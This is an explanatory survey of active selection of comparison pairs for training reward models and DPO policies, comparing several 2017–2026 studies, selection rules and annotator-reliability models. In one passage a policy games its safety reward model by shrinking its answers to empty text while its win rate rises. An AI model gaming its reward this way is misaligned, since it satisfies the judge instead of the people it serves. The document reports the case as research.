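*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported mixed results for active selection at the start of this line of work. Judges watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. The team trained three reward models on different random samples of these comparisons. To select new pairs, it drew ten times as many candidates as the judges would see and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

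To test selection by disagreement, they repeated the experiments with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Selecting by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. They call the rule a "crude approximation" of how much each label would improve the result, which they would have preferred to measure. Three models also give only a rough estimate of variance.

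Collecting labels throughout training had a clearer benefit. When all the labels were collected at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

The labels in these experiments were also cheap. About 5,000 of them took five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Halving the number of labels would have saved only $18. Active selection is more useful when each label takes an expert several minutes.

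### Four rules and four pairs

Different selection rules can pick different pairs of responses to label. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and one response is "Soak it in cold water." A developer can pay for one label comparing that response with one of four others. An ensemble of reward models estimates how much better the cold-water answer is than each of the four, and gives a plausible range for each estimate.

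| Other response | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soak it in some cold water." | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Near-tie |
| "Cover it with salt." | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 | Near-tie, adjusted for uncertainty |
| "Pour white wine on it." | 2.0 | −0.6 to 4.6 | High disagreement |
| "Iron it dry." | 4.5 | 4.2 to 4.8 | Large margin |

The near-tie rule selects the smallest estimated gap, the large-margin rule the largest, and the high-disagreement rule the widest range. The adjusted rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from half the width of the range, which gives 1.0 for salt, 0.6 for white wine, 0.1 for the reworded answer and −4.2 for ironing.

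The plain near-tie rule wastes its label here. The model predicts roughly even odds for both the reworded answer and the salt, but for different reasons. Judges would always split on the reworded answer because neither version is better, and the model's prediction already reflects this. With salt, the model lacks data (epistemic uncertainty), and one side may turn out to be clearly better.

A single predicted probability can't show whether judges are evenly divided on a pair or there is too little data to tell. If judges have split 500 to 500, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A 2 to 2 split gives the same estimate with a standard error of 25 points, and an ensemble's predictions should be more spread out.

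Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a label teaches a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. With a single feature, the information is

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two responses' features)²,

where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first response. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and only 0.01 at 99%, so a label on the ironing pair teaches little. But the second factor is close to zero for the reworded answer. The most informative pairs have similar quality and very different content.

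### Near-ties and the number of labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, proposed the adjusted rule, which picks the salt pair. They aim to correctly predict which response judges prefer for every pair in a fixed set. A wide range doesn't matter for this purpose if all of it lies on the same side of zero.

They show the advantage with d unrelated pairs, where a label on one pair gives no information about the others. All but one of the pairs have a true gap of 1, and the last has a small gap ε. The error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so finding the better response in a pair takes a number of labels proportional to 1/gap². A rule that always picks the pair with the widest range spreads its labels almost evenly, so the easy pairs keep receiving labels until the hard one is settled, for a total of about d/ε². Random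 choice would need about as many because it also spreads its labels almost evenly.

The adjusted rule stops labeling a pair once its range no longer includes zero, so it needs only about d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Zhao and Jun also analyze a more elaborate algorithm, which works in rounds and drops pairs as it settles them. They prove that the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the minimum for any strategy. The factor is about 1.2 if no true gap exceeds 2, but about 19 if gaps reach 5. The full bound also includes a warm-up phase, which would take several million labels in their simulation of 100 pairs with 15 features. The practical version they ran used 75. The theory therefore supports the idea behind the algorithm, but a developer can't use it to estimate how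 many labels to buy.

The aim is also debatable. In the example with 100 pairs, half of the 200 labels go to a single pair whose responses are almost equally good. A policy would lose little if the reward model got that pair wrong, and human judges make more mistakes on close pairs.

Zhao and Jun tested their simpler rule on real data by training only the last layer of a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, choosing 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule gave higher accuracy than random choice and four other selection rules. The plain near-tie rule lagged at first, probably because early estimates of the gaps are poor, but later almost caught up. A rule that selects for varied features without using the labels did well early but then stopped improving.

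They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two large public reward models gave the picks made with the adjusted rule higher average scores than those made with any alternative, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

In the simulation, the plain near-tie rule did far worse than all the others. It concentrated on 40 hard pairs that differed from the rest in much the same way, which provided little information about the other 60. The test favored the researchers' own algorithm because it counted the pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its uncertainty, which is almost exactly what that algorithm is designed to achieve.

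### Selection without a reward model

Selection did much less well in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies directly on comparisons with DPO. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and wrote new responses throughout training. The judges were three public reward models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

The active method first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the policy gave its own responses the lowest average log-probability. It then chose the response pairs from these prompts with the largest implicit reward margin. In DPO, a response's implicit reward is proportional to log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the response and π₀ is the probability before training.

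The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting version in some of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge.

| Task and policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
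| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver, a safety reward model | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Random choice had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit, but this understates the harm in several combinations, where it made the policy clearly worse.

Each cycle of labeling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. If an hour on the graphics processor costs $3, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle. Skywork paid its annotators $0.10 to $0.70 per label, so selection would pay for itself if it saved two human labels per cycle. It usually saved none, which is a stronger argument against this rule than the computing cost.

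Oh and colleagues report that Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed under random choice on the harmlessness task. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice but did not change under active selection. In one collapse, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. Beaver apparently scored an empty answer as safer than most real ones, so the policy had over-optimized against its judge.

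The evidence that active selection prevents collapses is thin. Each combination was run three times, so an average fall of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 could come from one run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed. Of the 27 combinations, six lost more than 9 points of average accuracy under random choice, and three did under active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under active selection but not under random choice.

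### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got much better results with large margins. Thirty open language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the quality of every response and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked one pair of responses per prompt, and a large Qwen model judged which was better. The ensemble trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

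The rules included infomax and double Thompson sampling, which Google DeepMind had tested in 2024, and two that did not use the ensemble:

- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no labels.

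Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for finding response pairs with large score gaps using few labels. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from its plausible range and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would be most likely to beat the other if its score were at the top of its range and the other's were at the bottom.

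They used each resulting dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO, both starting from Tulu 3 8B. The table gives the judge's average scores (from 1 to 5) for the preferred and rejected responses. It also gives the policy's average gain on four benchmarks and the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, both in percentage points.

| Rule | Preferred / rejected response | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
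|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 / 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 3.7 / 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 / 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 / 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 / 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 4.8 / 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 / 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The rules that find large gaps clearly produced the best policies. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. AlpacaEval 2 contributed the most to these gains, but DRTS also gained an average of 8.3 points on the other three benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for random choice.

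Reward models benefited less. They needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the whole original UltraFeedback dataset, a reduction of about a third. Active selection's advantage over random choice is also uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds and found average gains of 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result of 27.8 for random choice. The repeated runs may have used settings tuned for policies, which would have disadvantaged them. With prompts from the Tulu 3 preference mix, random choice gave a better reward model than DRTS but a worse one than DeltaUCB.

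DeltaQwen produced the best policies but the worst reward models. Since it uses no labels from a judge, the policy's improvement must come from the large difference in quality between the paired responses. All the responses come from just two models, so a reward model trained on this dataset may learn to recognize their styles instead of judging quality.

The label savings also exclude a large amount of earlier training data and computing. The ensemble's small networks are built on top of a Skywork reward model that had already learned from millions of comparisons, so selection relied on that earlier training. Generating the responses took about 600 GPU hours, and scoring them all took another 600, although a developer would need to judge only the selected pairs. Selection took 32 hours.

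### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

With the same prompts, responses and judge, the policy's gain ranged from 1.6 to 13.7 points depending on the selection rule. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and it has some weaknesses. At the start of training the policy is identical to its earlier version, so every implicit reward is zero and the margins are uninformative. Later, a large margin means that the policy has already learned a strong preference. If the judge agrees with that preference, the label changes the policy little, because the DPO loss, like a reward model's, produces the largest gradients on pairs that the model gets wrong. The entropy formula also sums over the whole response, so it favors prompts with long answers.

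Large margins worked better in *ActiveUltraFeedback* because they came from a separate ensemble that could identify good responses before the policy had learned to prefer them.

In one test, DRTS raised the policy's average score by 11.2 points when the candidate pool included all 30 models, but by only 1.7 with the 15 largest, a smaller gain than random choice achieved with the full pool. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. Selection can't find a large quality gap if all the responses are about equally good. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, one policy wrote every response, which probably left few large gaps.

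However, a varied pool isn't always necessary. Google DeepMind's experiments also drew every response from one policy, and selection still saved many labels. Unlike the experiments by Oh and colleagues, they used a reward model.

**Keeping a reward model.** A reward model applies what it learns from one label to every later response it scores. Without one, a label directly affects only the two responses in the pair, and any wider benefit depends on how the policy generalizes. The best pairs for finding out what judges want may therefore be poor examples for training a policy directly. The results for Infomax fit this explanation. It did slightly better than random choice for reward models, though that difference could be chance, and 3 points worse for policies.

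*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides further support, though the researchers chose prompts instead of pairs. They had a policy write several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to predict the preference within each pair of responses. The variance of these predictions is zero if the model predicts a tie for every pair. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the upper bound is 10 times smaller.

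The proof shows that a policy can't learn much from prompts with uniform responses. It doesn't show that the other prompts will help, but the experiments suggest that they do. Policies trained on high-variance prompts outperformed those trained on random ones, and training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts gave better results than training on the full dataset.

Double Thompson sampling did very well in a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment but badly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, even for training reward models. The two experiments tested different skills. In the 2024 experiment, the reward model had to find the best of 100 responses, so it benefited from training on comparisons between two strong candidates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a reward model can tell a correct answer from wrong ones. That is hard to learn from a dataset with very few bad answers.

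The strength of the random baseline depends on how the policy is trained. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, random choice gained 4.6 points with DPO, while DRTS gained 12.7. With SimPO, which also trains the policy directly on comparisons, the gains were 16.6 and 18.1. Switching from DPO to SimPO improved the random baseline by 12 points, more than the 8.1-point lead DRTS had over random choice under DPO, although most of that 12-point improvement was on AlpacaEval 2.

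With SimPO, random choice reached its high score only with a large dataset, so a developer with few labels would still have benefited from active selection. Oh and colleagues compared policies at the end of a fixed labeling budget, which could hide an early advantage for active selection. In a fixed collection such as Anthropic's, any advantage must disappear as the budget approaches the size of the collection, because every selection rule ends up choosing the same pairs.

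The pool and the reward model seem to explain the most, but none of these experiments varied both. A direct test would apply the rules from *ActiveUltraFeedback* to responses from a single policy, once with a reward model that keeps learning and once with one that stays fixed.

### Choosing who labels

Developers can also choose which annotator sees a pair. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability β. The probability that the annotator prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of β × (r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the response with the higher reward.

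Under this model, the information in a label becomes β²p(1 − p) times the squared difference in features. When two responses are tied, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. If the true gap is 3, the less reliable annotator provides more than four times as much, because the reliable one would pick the better response 99.8% of the time, which reveals little about the size of the gap. The reliable annotator is still the better choice if the goal is only to learn which response is better.

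A doctor might be reliable on medical questions but no better than anyone else on poetry, so the best annotator depends on the pair. Liu and colleagues developed a method, dual active learning, that lets reliability vary with the type of prompt and chooses the pair and the annotator together.

A single reliability score may also fail to distinguish unusual preferences from carelessness, so a developer who sends pairs only to the highest-scoring annotators will rarely collect labels from people with minority tastes.
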